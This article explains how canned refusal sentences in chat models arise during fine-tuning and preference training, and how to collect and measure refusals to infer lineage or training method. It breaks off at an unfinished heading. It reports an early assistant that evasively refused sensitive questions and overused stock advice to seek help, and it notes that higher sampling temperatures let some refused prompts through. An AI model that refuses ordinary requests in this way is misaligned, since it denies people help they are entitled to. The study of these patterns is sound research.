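# What canned refusal templates reveal about how safety training was done

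## What a refusal template is and why models share them

A refusal template is a fixed or nearly fixed wording that a chat model reuses to decline different requests. "I can't help with that" is common in Meta's Llama 3.1, and "I'm sorry, but I cannot" opens many refusals from Alibaba's Qwen models. Both appear in *From Threat to Tool* (2025), which lists the most frequent openings from three model families across 2,000 harmful prompts. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how models refuse, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) record that a January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 answered one harmful request with only "I'm really sorry, but I can't assist with that request." This reply is also a bare refusal, meaning one that gives no reason.

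None of these wordings depends on what the user asked, and no programmer stored them for the model to look up. The model produces each sentence word by word, from probabilities it learned in training. So where did the sentence come from? Company employees may have written it as a model answer, but it may also have come from a purchased dataset, a rival's chatbot or a web page. (Some refusals do come from ordinary software. In 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, a separate safety filter blocked the request, and a filter's message carries no information about how the model learned to refuse.)

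### The stages of training

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first, they train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The result is a base model, which has no settled way of refusing. Given a question about making counterfeit money, it may continue with instructions, a scolding forum reply or three more questions.

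The next step is fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These examples pair requests with good answers, and the objective is still to predict the next token. Safety training teaches a model which requests to decline and how. It usually starts during fine-tuning, with examples that pair harmful requests with refusals.

The third stage is reinforcement learning from preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier state. Some developers replace the human judges with a model that grades answers against written rules. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the compared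 pairs without a separate reward model. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes some combination of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO as typical for public-facing models.

The Allen Institute for AI releases the training data for Olmo 3, its open model family, and a copy of the model after every stage, so readers can compare the sizes of the stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the base model trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The Instruct version then trained on about 2.2 million fine-tuning examples and 260,000 preference pairs, followed by a round of reinforcement learning.

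### How one sentence becomes dominant

Refusal templates start in the training data. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) gives an unusually explicit recipe, in which the target answer for every harmful prompt was drawn at random from 20 fixed refusals, such as "I must decline that request." The variety was meant to keep the model from learning a single pattern. But a model that matched this data exactly would still have only 20 ways to decline, and would use each about 5% of the time, whatever the request.

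Training on such pairs lowers the loss. Each token of the target answer adds $-\ln p$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. Suppose the answers to 100 harmful prompts all begin with "Sorry, I can't help with that" and continue with a sentence about the particular request. The table gives invented probabilities for a base model before fine-tuning, treating each word as one token. The last column, $1-p$, is how strongly one training example pushes up the score of the correct word.

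| Word | Probability $p$ (invented) | Loss $-\ln p$ | Push $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| I | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| can't | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| help | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| with | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| that | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The first word accounts for 63% of the sentence's loss. Raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.90 reduces the loss by 4.5 on each of the 100 examples, or 450 in total. The same increase for a word like "counterfeiting", which occurs in only one of the 100 answers, reduces the total by just 4.5. The loss therefore falls fastest when the model learns the shared opening, and the model learns the request-specific part of the answer more slowly.

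The later words of the template take little training because a base model can already guess them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured this on two Llama base models with 256 harmful instructions. The probability of the next token in a refusal climbed sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They also prove that where the base model already gives the right token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its next-token probabilities (the signal that moves the weights) is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, with $C$ a constant. The proof assumes near-certainty, and 0.5 is far from that, so the theorem is best read as describing a tendency. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, give a different reason why later words get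 less training signal. They say that an early word influences every prediction after it and so collects signal from many terms of the loss, while a late word counts mainly toward its own.

Either way, the change comes at the start of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) showed that a model without safety training becomes less harmful if someone starts its answer with a refusal phrase. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the single token "I" opens the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and does not establish that later training affects only style.

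The opening also spreads to prompts outside the training set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the effect of one small training step on the first token as

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt in the training example, $y$ its answer, $x'$ some other prompt and $\eta$ the step size. $G$ is the correction that the example calls for, and $A$ turns changes in scores into changes in log-probability. The important term is $K$, which measures how far the two prompts depend on the same weights. If two prompts about weapons have a large $K$, a lesson on one raises "Sorry" for the other as well. The same goes for a harmless prompt that happens to look like a harmful one.

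Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this with controlled fine-tuning. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals. Putting a stock refusal sentence before the explanation made Llama-3.1-8B's first-word probabilities more concentrated than training on explanations alone, both on harmful prompts and on harmless questions that sound dangerous. On one set of those harmless questions, the model complied 39% of the time, against 71% with explanations alone. Replacing the stock sentence with fifteen hand-written variants raised compliance to 55%. In another run, they attached the stock sentence only to the roughly 51 answers whose prompts contained the word "shoot", and this was enough to tie refusal to that word. Compliance with harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with harmless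 "kill" questions barely changed.

Reward training can then narrow the choice further. Reinforcement learning favours giving the highest-scoring answer nearly every time over matching the spread of the training data, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive how strong the effect is. If a share $p$ of raters prefers answer $y$ to its only alternative, the optimal model after training produces $y$ with probability

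$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting, typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

To continue the invented example, suppose the fine-tuned model uses "Sorry, I can't help with that" 60% of the time and "I'm not able to do that" 40% of the time, and raters prefer the first by 55 to 45. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds for the first wording become $(60/40) \times (55/45)^{10}$, or about 11 to 1, so its share rises from 60% to 92%. With $\beta = 0.01$, the second wording almost disappears. A stronger preference can have the same effect even at $\beta = 0.1$. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, an 80% preference becomes a probability of 99.9999%. These figures describe the optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

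Raters probably lean toward stock phrases. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. But the same paper cautions that a loss of variety is not guaranteed, and that some models come out more varied than their target data. Variety can also be lost before the reward stage. Karouzos and colleagues found that, averaged over 15 tasks, fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's variety of meaning in Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO removed another 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. In Olmo 3's Think version, which was fine-tuned on the outputs of just two other models, fine-tuning removed 62% and reinforcement learning restored 4%. None of the 15 tasks concerns refusals, but if refusals follow the same pattern, the example answers used in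 fine-tuning are the first place to look for the source of a fixed sentence.

### Five explanations for a shared wording

Two models can come to refuse in the same words in five ways, and more than one can apply at once. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the fine-tuned weights of Olmo 3 Think and was then trained on data drawn partly from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so a stock phrase in its refusals could have come from either source.

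Models may share a refusal template because they descend from the same weights. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models whose weights were used to make it. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) builds test cases from four common kinds of descendant: models with weights stored at lower precision (quantized), models with small add-on weights (adapters), models with further fine-tuning, and merges of several models. Models with a common ancestor should have weights and internal states that match far more closely than those of two networks trained separately. Their refusal wording is less certain to match, because the template usually enters after the base model is finished. Two developers who start from the same base model and do their own safety training may therefore end up with different refusals. A descendant inherits the template only if its ancestor already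 had it and later fine-tuning left it unchanged.

**Training on the other model's outputs.** Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate method, which leading labs routinely apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. A student should resemble one particular teacher, as it was when the developer collected its answers, across whatever subjects the developer asked about. The resemblance should include habits and mistakes unrelated to refusing, but the two models' weights need not be similar. A missing template is weak evidence against distillation, because the developer may have deleted the refusals before training or asked the teacher only about mathematics.

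**The same dataset or contractor.** Two companies can buy or download the same example answers without either having used the other's model. Their models should then share even the dataset's rare lines, in roughly the dataset's proportions, and the resemblance should fade on subjects the dataset does not cover. A line such as "I have to refuse to continue with this prompt," one of the 20 templates in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, is therefore more useful to an investigator than a statement that the model can't help. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) notes that refusals in fine-tuning data greatly affect safety behaviour, yet most such datasets are proprietary, which makes a shared source hard to confirm. If the companies shared a contractor, whose writers may follow one style guide for several clients, there may be no common file to find.

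**Text from the web.** Contamination is the presence of other models' outputs in training data, either deliberately, as in distillation, or by accident. Models now write a significant portion of online text, as Slocum and colleagues note, and people post chatbot conversations, including refusals. Models also memorise sequences more readily when they recur in training data, according to *ParaPO* (2025). Only this explanation predicts that the wording will appear in the base model before its developer has done any fine-tuning, and that it will be missing from base models whose training data predates the phrase. Contamination is more likely to spread famous phrases than obscure ones. It can also bring in another company's name, which is how xAI explained a 2023 refusal in which its chatbot Grok cited OpenAI's policy.

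Developers can adopt similar refusal styles independently, because English has only so many short ways to say no and they face similar raters, users and complaints. Li and colleagues document a possible example in OpenAI and Anthropic models. Those released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and by early 2026 the rate at both companies was 4% or lower, although their refusals developed differently in other respects. Models that converged this way should share generic phrases and broad habits, but show no unusual agreement in rare sentences, a teacher model's mistakes or weights.

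Unrelated models normally resemble each other to some degree, but how much is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models on open-ended requests and found that different models often produce the same phrases word for word. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that, across several languages, most pairs of models resemble each other more than pairs of people do. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the 2025 paper set its similarity threshold too low, because 20% to 32% of answer pairs that express different ideas pass it simply by answering the same prompt. The original pairs still passed two to three times as often as those pairs. None of this work shows that the models converged independently, since shared data and web text would produce the same overlap. An investigator who suspects that two models are connected therefore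 has to compare their likeness with the likeness between models with no known connection, which requires refusals from many models, gathered in the same way.

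## Collecting refusals and measuring how fixed they are

Models refuse requests about some subjects far more often than others, so the choice of prompts determines much of what an investigator finds. The 16 models that Li and colleagues tested refused about 95% of requests about violent crime, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. GPT-4o refused every request about violent crime and 20% of those for specialised advice. An investigator who asks only about weapons could easily conclude that a model uses the same refusal sentence for every subject, when it uses that sentence only for weapons.

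To avoid this, Li and colleagues spread 200 prompts over 14 categories of harm. They took candidates from SORRY-Bench, a test set of harmful requests, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and sorted them with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. They started with ten prompts from each category and added 60 from the real conversations, with a cap of 25 prompts per category because hate and sexual content dominate that collection. They removed near-duplicates using a cut-off of 0.8 for Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. They also dropped requests to make an offensive text more polite, since these contain harmful words but ask for nothing harmful.

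Each model answered each prompt once, giving 3,200 answers. One answer per prompt is enough to show whether a sentence recurs across prompts. Testing whether a model refuses the same prompt in the same way each time requires asking it repeatedly, and the result depends heavily on the temperature.

### Settings to record

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

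$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If "sorry" is 20 times as likely as the next most likely token at $T=1$, the ratio at $T=2$ is the square root of that, about 4.5 to 1. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Repeating a prompt under greedy decoding gives the investigator almost no new information, because the answer hardly ever changes.

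Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, show how much temperature affects refusal templates. Under greedy decoding, 87 of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". They then sampled ten answers to each harmful prompt from three test sets that the model had refused under greedy decoding. The share of refusals that began with a stock opening from their list was 75.8% at a temperature of 1 and 51.1% at a temperature of 2. The model's weights were the same throughout, so two models measured at different temperatures can seem to have been trained differently when only the temperature differs.

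Raising the temperature can also stop a model from refusing. Of the prompts Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 17% got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries at a temperature of 1, and 25% did at a temperature of 2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3% and 16%. The record should also include the rule that cuts off unlikely tokens before sampling, because with Llama's default rule, 70.5% of answers at a temperature of 1.5 were garbled, and Howard and colleagues had to switch to another rule.

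A system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's message, can also cause refusals. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) asked three small models for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a system prompt forbidding it. With the ban in place, the models' first-token probabilities moved toward those seen for harmful requests. An investigator who cannot see the system prompt may therefore mistake a refusal caused by the operator's instructions for one caused by safety training.

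Records should also note whether a model was in reasoning mode, in which it writes out its thinking before it answers. In Li and colleagues' data, this mode cut the share of Qwen3-32B's refusals that were bare from 18% to 9%, although other models changed less. The exact version and date matter because models can become unavailable. When Li and colleagues set out to repeat their collection in August 2026, 3 of the 16 models were no longer available through the service they had used. Anyone who had saved only the percentages could not have checked the wording of those models' refusals.

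### Separating the model's words from a filter's

Safety filters blocked 58 of the requests in Li and colleagues' collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 each had 19 requests blocked, or 9.5% of their prompts, and most of the other 20 were sent to the Claude 4.6 models. The filters blocked no requests to the Meta or Qwen models.

These blocks were easy to recognise because the researchers used an API, the interface through which programs call a model, which returned either an empty answer or a code for a safety stop. A consumer app can instead print its own apology in the chat window, where it looks like the model's text. Raising the temperature through an API should help to tell them apart, because a learned template then varies more in wording, as Qwen's did, while a stored message should stay exactly the same.

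Removing the blocked prompts can still leave a skewed comparison between models. If a filter catches the most extreme requests, the filtered model's own refusals come mostly from milder ones, while a model without a filter has to respond to both. A fair comparison of wording uses only prompts that both models refused in their own words.

### Finding the refusals

Most researchers use software to pick out the refusals because they have thousands of answers to sort. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are refusals, and recall is the share of refusals that the software flags. A method can have high precision but low recall, or the reverse.

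The simplest way to identify refusals is to search answers for listed phrases. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models from harmful fine-tuning, counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of six strings, including "sorry", "cannot" and "it is not". This rule wrongly counts some ordinary answers as refusals, such as an explanation that yeast cannot survive boiling.

Lists of refusal phrases also miss refusals that are worded differently. Howard and colleagues extended a standard list for each model with openings learned from that model's own refusals. The extended list still missed about 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals under greedy decoding, compared with 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Across seven models, 37% of the missed refusals opened by deflecting, for example with a statement of the assistant's purpose, and 26% opened by objecting to the request. Another 25% were plain refusals with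 wording not on the list, such as "No, I cannot". Only 4% began as if to comply and declined later.

For the study of templates, this error is worse than it looks. A phrase list selects answers that contain stock phrases, so the refusals it finds will seem more fixed than the model's refusals really are. At a temperature of 2, only about half of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals had a listed opening. An investigator who collected refusals with that list would have thrown away the other half and concluded that the model nearly always used stock openings. Base models suffer most, because they have not learned the phrases. In one Gemma base model, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found refusals of harmless questions at a rate of 0.4% by string matching and 3.2% with a safety classifier, although for the fine-tuned versions the classifier usually gave the lower figure. (*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) studies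 how different kinds of training affect refusal.)

**Trained classifiers** judge the whole answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested WildGuard, an open model that reads both the request and the response. WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of answers, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. Both figures exclude the hardest cases, where the annotators disagreed. Howard and colleagues took the majority vote of WildGuard and two other classifiers. This panel matched the human majority on 45 of 50 answers, while WildGuard alone matched it on 48. The panel's five errors were all answers it wrongly called refusals, and the annotators had split two to one on each.

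A good classifier can still produce mostly false alarms when refusals are rare. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) tested six detectors on OpenOrca, a fine-tuning dataset of 4.2 million answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A judge model labeled the answers in five passes, and this comparison used only those on which all five agreed. WildGuard found 96.8% of the answers that failed to deliver what the user asked, but its precision was 19.5%. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the compliant answers. Because compliant answers outnumbered the others by 74 to 1, even this small error rate produced more false alarms than correct detections. On harmful prompts, where about 77% of answers are refusals, the same error rates would give a precision of about 98%.

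The other five detectors did much worse on OpenOrca. A widely reused list of 13 refusal openings had 12.6% precision and 6.3% recall. Part of the gap exists because Glass and Miron also counted as refusals some answers that the list's designers never meant it to find, such as a statement that a passage does not contain the requested fact.

**A language model as judge** can follow more detailed rules. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 label 7,376 answers using written criteria. An answer counts as a refusal if it says "it's important to note" and never gets to the point, or if it stays on the topic of a harmful request but leaves out the usable details. A request for clarification counts as ambiguous. Li and colleagues would instead call an answer partial compliance if it delivered a recognisable part of what the user wanted. Two studies can therefore report different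 refusal rates for identical text.

Judge models are also inconsistent. In Glass and Miron's work, 52–60% of the answers that a judge flagged in any one pass were not flagged in all five. A second judge model, given the same instructions, agreed with only 19.5% of the unanimous flags, mainly because it treated "the text does not say" as a valid answer. People also disagree about borderline cases. Two annotators in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) agreed on 97% of full refusals but only 49% of partial ones. Their overall agreement was still 96% because full refusals made up 86% of the sample.

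### Detecting a refusal from its first token

An investigator with access to token probabilities can estimate whether a model will refuse without generating the answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) chooses a set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens that usually open a model's refusals and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t$$

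For Gemma 2B, the set contains a single token. One token would nearly be enough for Llama-3 8B too. In *SDialog* (2025), the model gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its answers to harmful requests, while its answers to harmless requests began in many ways. The sum is quick to compute, but according to the 2024 paper, generating and reading the full answer is still the most accurate test.

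Kainan and Zychlinski removed the need to choose tokens by hand. They recorded the log-probabilities of every possible first token for about 3,000 chats of four kinds: harmful requests, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. They then gave each new chat the majority label of the three most similar chats in the set. Accuracy ranged from 0.974 to 0.998 across seven models. For OpenAI's and Google's models, they could see only the 20 most likely tokens, which was still enough. For reasoning models, they inserted an empty thinking block so that the first token would begin the answer.

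The "refusal" label was given to every prompt from a set of harmful requests, without checking whether each model had refused. These accuracies therefore show that first tokens separate harmful requests from thanks and small talk, which is a little easier than separating refusals from compliance. Requests with missing material, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below, also landed near the refusals. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, on multiple-choice questions, first-token probabilities often misrepresent the answer a model then writes, and warned about sensitive topics in particular.

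First tokens also reveal little about wording, since "I can't fulfill that request" and "I'm sorry, but I can't assist" both start with the token "I" in many models. For a study of templates, it makes more sense to find refusals with a classifier or judge, check a sample by hand, and only then compare the exact text.

### Sorting refusals by the reason given

Li and colleagues sorted refusals by the main reason given: bare (no reason), capacity-based (a claimed lack of ability or information), policy-based (the model's rules) and ethics-based (the request is harmful, illegal or wrong). They did not count "As an AI" as a reason on its own. If a refusal gave several reasons, they classified it by the one closest to the words of refusal.

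Two researchers labelled 100 answers by these rules and agreed on every decision about whether the model had complied and, for the 77 refusals, on every reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, acting as judge for the whole collection, matched the final human labels on 95 of the 100 answers and on 72 of the 77 reasons. Since some matches happen by luck, the study also reports Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

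where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.86 for both decisions. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GPT-5.5 about as well on these two questions and perfectly on apologies. The two agreed much less (0.41) on whether a refusal recommended a better course of action, so counts of apologies and bare refusals deserve more trust than counts of subtler habits. The second judge had a problem of its own: its provider's safety filter blocked 5 of the 100 examples.

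Overall, the models complied fully with 17% of the requests, complied partly with 4% and refused 77% in their own words. Filters accounted for most of the rest. Of the 2,461 refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% were bare, 6% cited policy and 1% claimed inability. The models differed widely, as the table shows. It lists 12 models because 4 of the study's 16 entries are the same models with reasoning switched on. The table's figures are shares of each model's own refusals.

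| Model | Bare | Apologises | Criticises the request | Mentions its role as an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 94% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 40% | 55% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 4% | 61% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 40% | 88% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 0% | 78% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 1% | 82% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 4% | 91% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 10% | 25% | 78% | 3% |
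| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 14% | 84% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 61% | 72% | 10% |

GPT-4o and the two Llama models stand out. They mostly refused without giving a reason, and each had one refusal it used most often. GPT-4o's was "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama-3.1-8B's was "I can't fulfill that request," and Llama-3.1-70B's was "I can't assist with that request." The last is GPT-4o's sentence without the apology, but a match this short and generic proves little.

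### Grouping variants and computing the share

When counting refusals, an investigator can ignore differences in capitalization, punctuation and apostrophe style without losing much. It is also better to compare only the first sentences, because an added offer of help can make matching refusals look different. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes adds "Is there something else I can help you with?", and the longer refusal has a Jaccard similarity of only 0.38 to the one without the offer.

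Small changes in wording are harder to handle. GPT-4o also writes "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." The two versions share eight of nine distinct words, a similarity of 0.89, so a cut-off of 0.8 groups them together. Llama-3.1-8B switches between "fulfill" and "accommodate". Those two sentences are plainly the same template, but they share only four of six distinct words, a similarity of 0.67, so the same cut-off separates them. Refusals are so short that one word can change which group a sentence falls into, so the groups need checking by eye.

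Some templates have a blank for the subject of the request. Howard and colleagues describe a Gemma refusal that starts "I can help you with X", promises to follow safety guidelines and then declines. If investigators replace the subject with a placeholder before counting, these refusals count as one template. They should report results both before and after grouping, since looser grouping makes a model look more repetitive.

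Suppose the $N$ refusals fall into groups of size $n_1, n_2, \dots$, with the largest first. Two numbers describe how fixed they are:

$$s = \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\log_2\frac{n_k}{N}$$

The share $s$ is the fraction of refusals that use the most common wording. The entropy $H$, in bits, also depends on how the other refusals are spread across wordings. It is zero if all $N$ refusals are the same and $\log_2 N$ if they are all different. The effective number of wordings, $2^H$, is the number of equally common wordings that would have the same entropy.

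GPT-4o provides a worked example. Li and colleagues examined 144 of its bare refusals and found 72% identical, which is about 104 refusals with the same sentence, so $s = 0.72$. The entropy depends on the other 40, and the published percentage does not fix how they were distributed. It does set limits:

| The other 40 refusals | Entropy $H$ | Effective number of wordings |
|---|---|---|
| All share one second wording | 0.85 bits | 1.8 |
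| All differ from one another | 2.33 bits | 5.0 |

Even the upper figure is far below the 7.17 bits that 144 different sentences would give, and well below the 4.32 bits from choosing evenly among 20 stock refusals, as in the training recipe described earlier. GPT-4o's bare refusals were therefore highly fixed, however the remaining 40 were worded. Counting the version with "but" as part of the main group would raise that group's share further.

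The 72% is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 79% if the prompts are treated as a random draw from similar ones. The share also depends on the denominator. The 104 identical sentences make up 72% of the bare refusals examined, 66% of all 157 refusals, and 52% of the answers to the 200 prompts. Entropy is more sensitive to sample size than the share is, because a small sample misses rare wordings. To compare a model that refused 157 times with one that refused 110 times, an investigator should draw 110 refusals at random from the first, compute the entropy, and repeat this several times.

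### Measuring models that no longer apologise

OpenAI has largely abandoned the style of GPT-4o's stock sentence. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely apologise, and bare refusals have also become rare in OpenAI's models. This makes template evidence harder to gather from recent models. GPT-5.3 gave 16 bare refusals to 200 prompts, so an investigator would need about 1,800 prompts to collect as many as the 144 from GPT-4o. Collecting that many from Claude Opus 4.6 would take more than 4,000 prompts. Phrase lists built around "sorry" will also miss more of these models' refusals.

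The decline may make an old template more informative when it appears. A new model that answers most harmful requests with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" resembles the GPT-4o of 2024 more than GPT-5.3, which could point to older training data. But the apology alone is weak evidence, because apology rates vary even within one model family. Qwen3-32B apologised in 61% of its refusals and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 14%.

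Where there is no fixed sentence to count, an investigator can compare how often models show particular habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned its role as an AI in 68% of its refusals, and no other model in the study did so in more than 10%. (The judge's agreement with people on this habit was only moderate to good, with a kappa of 0.71.)

These rates appear to be stable. In August 2026, Li and colleagues collected answers again from the 13 models still available, using 262 prompts, 138 of them from the first set. They compared the two collections' rates for every model and stylistic feature. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put everything in the same order, was .977, and .975 on the shared prompts alone. It is high partly because some features are rare in every model and others are common in nearly all. The average difference between the collections, 3.37 percentage points, is more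 useful in practice. Repeating the test could produce a gap of three or four points between two models, but could not plausibly explain Gemini's lead of 58 points.

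## Inferring the training method from the wording

An investigator who knows how a developer trained a model can often predict the broad style of its refusals. Inferring the method from the style is much less reliable, because several methods can teach the same sentence and one method can teach very different sentences. The style depends mostly on what the developer counted as a good refusal, and the developer can teach that standard through human raters, written rules or example answers.

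### Evasive answers and the constitutional method

Anthropic's early assistant often answered sensitive questions with "I can't answer that." *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) traces this habit to how Anthropic collected its data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful statements and picked the more harmful of two responses at each turn. Training then rewarded the model for resembling the responses they hadn't picked. A flat refusal contains nothing harmful, so it was probably enough for a very good score, and the model only had to recognise a harmful request to produce one. The data contained few examples from which the model could have learned to explain the danger or talk the user out of the plan, because the workers steered every conversation toward the more harmful response.

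Some earlier versions had a different stock response, telling users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed displeasure. The paper attributes this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset from this work, gives some outside support for Anthropic's account. A small model trained on the full dataset was asked how to replicate the impact of the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant. The same model trained on a filtered version began to list ways to do it. This is only one answer from each version, but the difference suggests that the evasiveness was in the data.

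Later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tried to replace evasive answers with explained objections in *Constitutional AI*. A model trained only for helpfulness answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers according to a written principle and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers under a set of 16 principles, and its 182,831 judgements replaced human judgements of harmlessness in reinforcement learning. People still judged helpfulness. The resulting model was almost never evasive and usually explained what was wrong with a request.

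Bai and colleagues meant their method to get rid of canned answers, but when they trained a model with it for too long, the model became overly harsh or began to add stock lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles used in training to discourage accusatory answers seemed to improve the tone, although the researchers judged this by reading samples and did not measure it.

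The paper also leaves open how much of the change came from the method. The earlier crowdworkers had looked only at harm. The new principles favoured answers that engaged with the user, and so did the new instructions for workers who compared the finished models. If human raters had been given those instructions from the start, they might have taught the model to explain itself too.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a new constitution, which it uses in training. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It is harder to trace a particular sentence in a refusal to an explanation than to a rule that requires an apology. The explanations do suggest that Claude will tend to give reasons, and the Claude 4.6 models rarely gave bare refusals. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, which predates the new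 constitution, rarely gave them either, so a low rate of bare refusals can't show which constitution Anthropic used.

### Answer templates in Llama 2

Meta trained Llama 2 partly by context distillation, which *Llama 2* (2023) describes. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a harmful prompt, saved the safer answer that resulted, and fine-tuned the model to give that answer without the instruction. For some prompts, the instruction also included an answer template, which outlined the steps for answering one category of risk but didn't prescribe the wording. The steps for misinformation were to refute the false claim, add context with sources, and point the user to further reading.

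Distillation could make a good answer vaguer, because the model tended to fall back on generic concerns. Meta therefore kept a distilled answer only if a safety reward model scored it above the original.

The paper prints two answers to a request for a silly guide claiming that the moon landing was faked. With the general instruction, the model declined and stated that the landing was not faked. With the answer template, it declined because of its "programming rules" and recommended fact-checking, but never said whether the landing had happened, even though the template's first step was to refute the false claim. A reader who knew the exact template would have predicted a different answer, and could hardly have worked out the template from the answer alone.

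It is also hard to tell which stage of training a phrase came from. Besides context distillation, Meta used a few thousand example answers from annotators, who were supposed to address any immediate danger, explain the risks and offer further information. It then switched to reinforcement learning. One sample from after the reinforcement learning stage begins "I cannot fulfill your request," explains why scam emails are wrong and ends with "Is there something else I can help you with?" The moon-landing answer that Meta produced with the general instruction ends with the same question.

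Llama-3.1-8B still uses both phrases almost word for word, although the style around them has changed and most of its refusals now give no reason. Meta may have reused old training examples or answers from an older model while changing its standard for a good refusal. But the phrases are ordinary enough that new annotators could have written them independently.

### OpenAI's rule for a short apology

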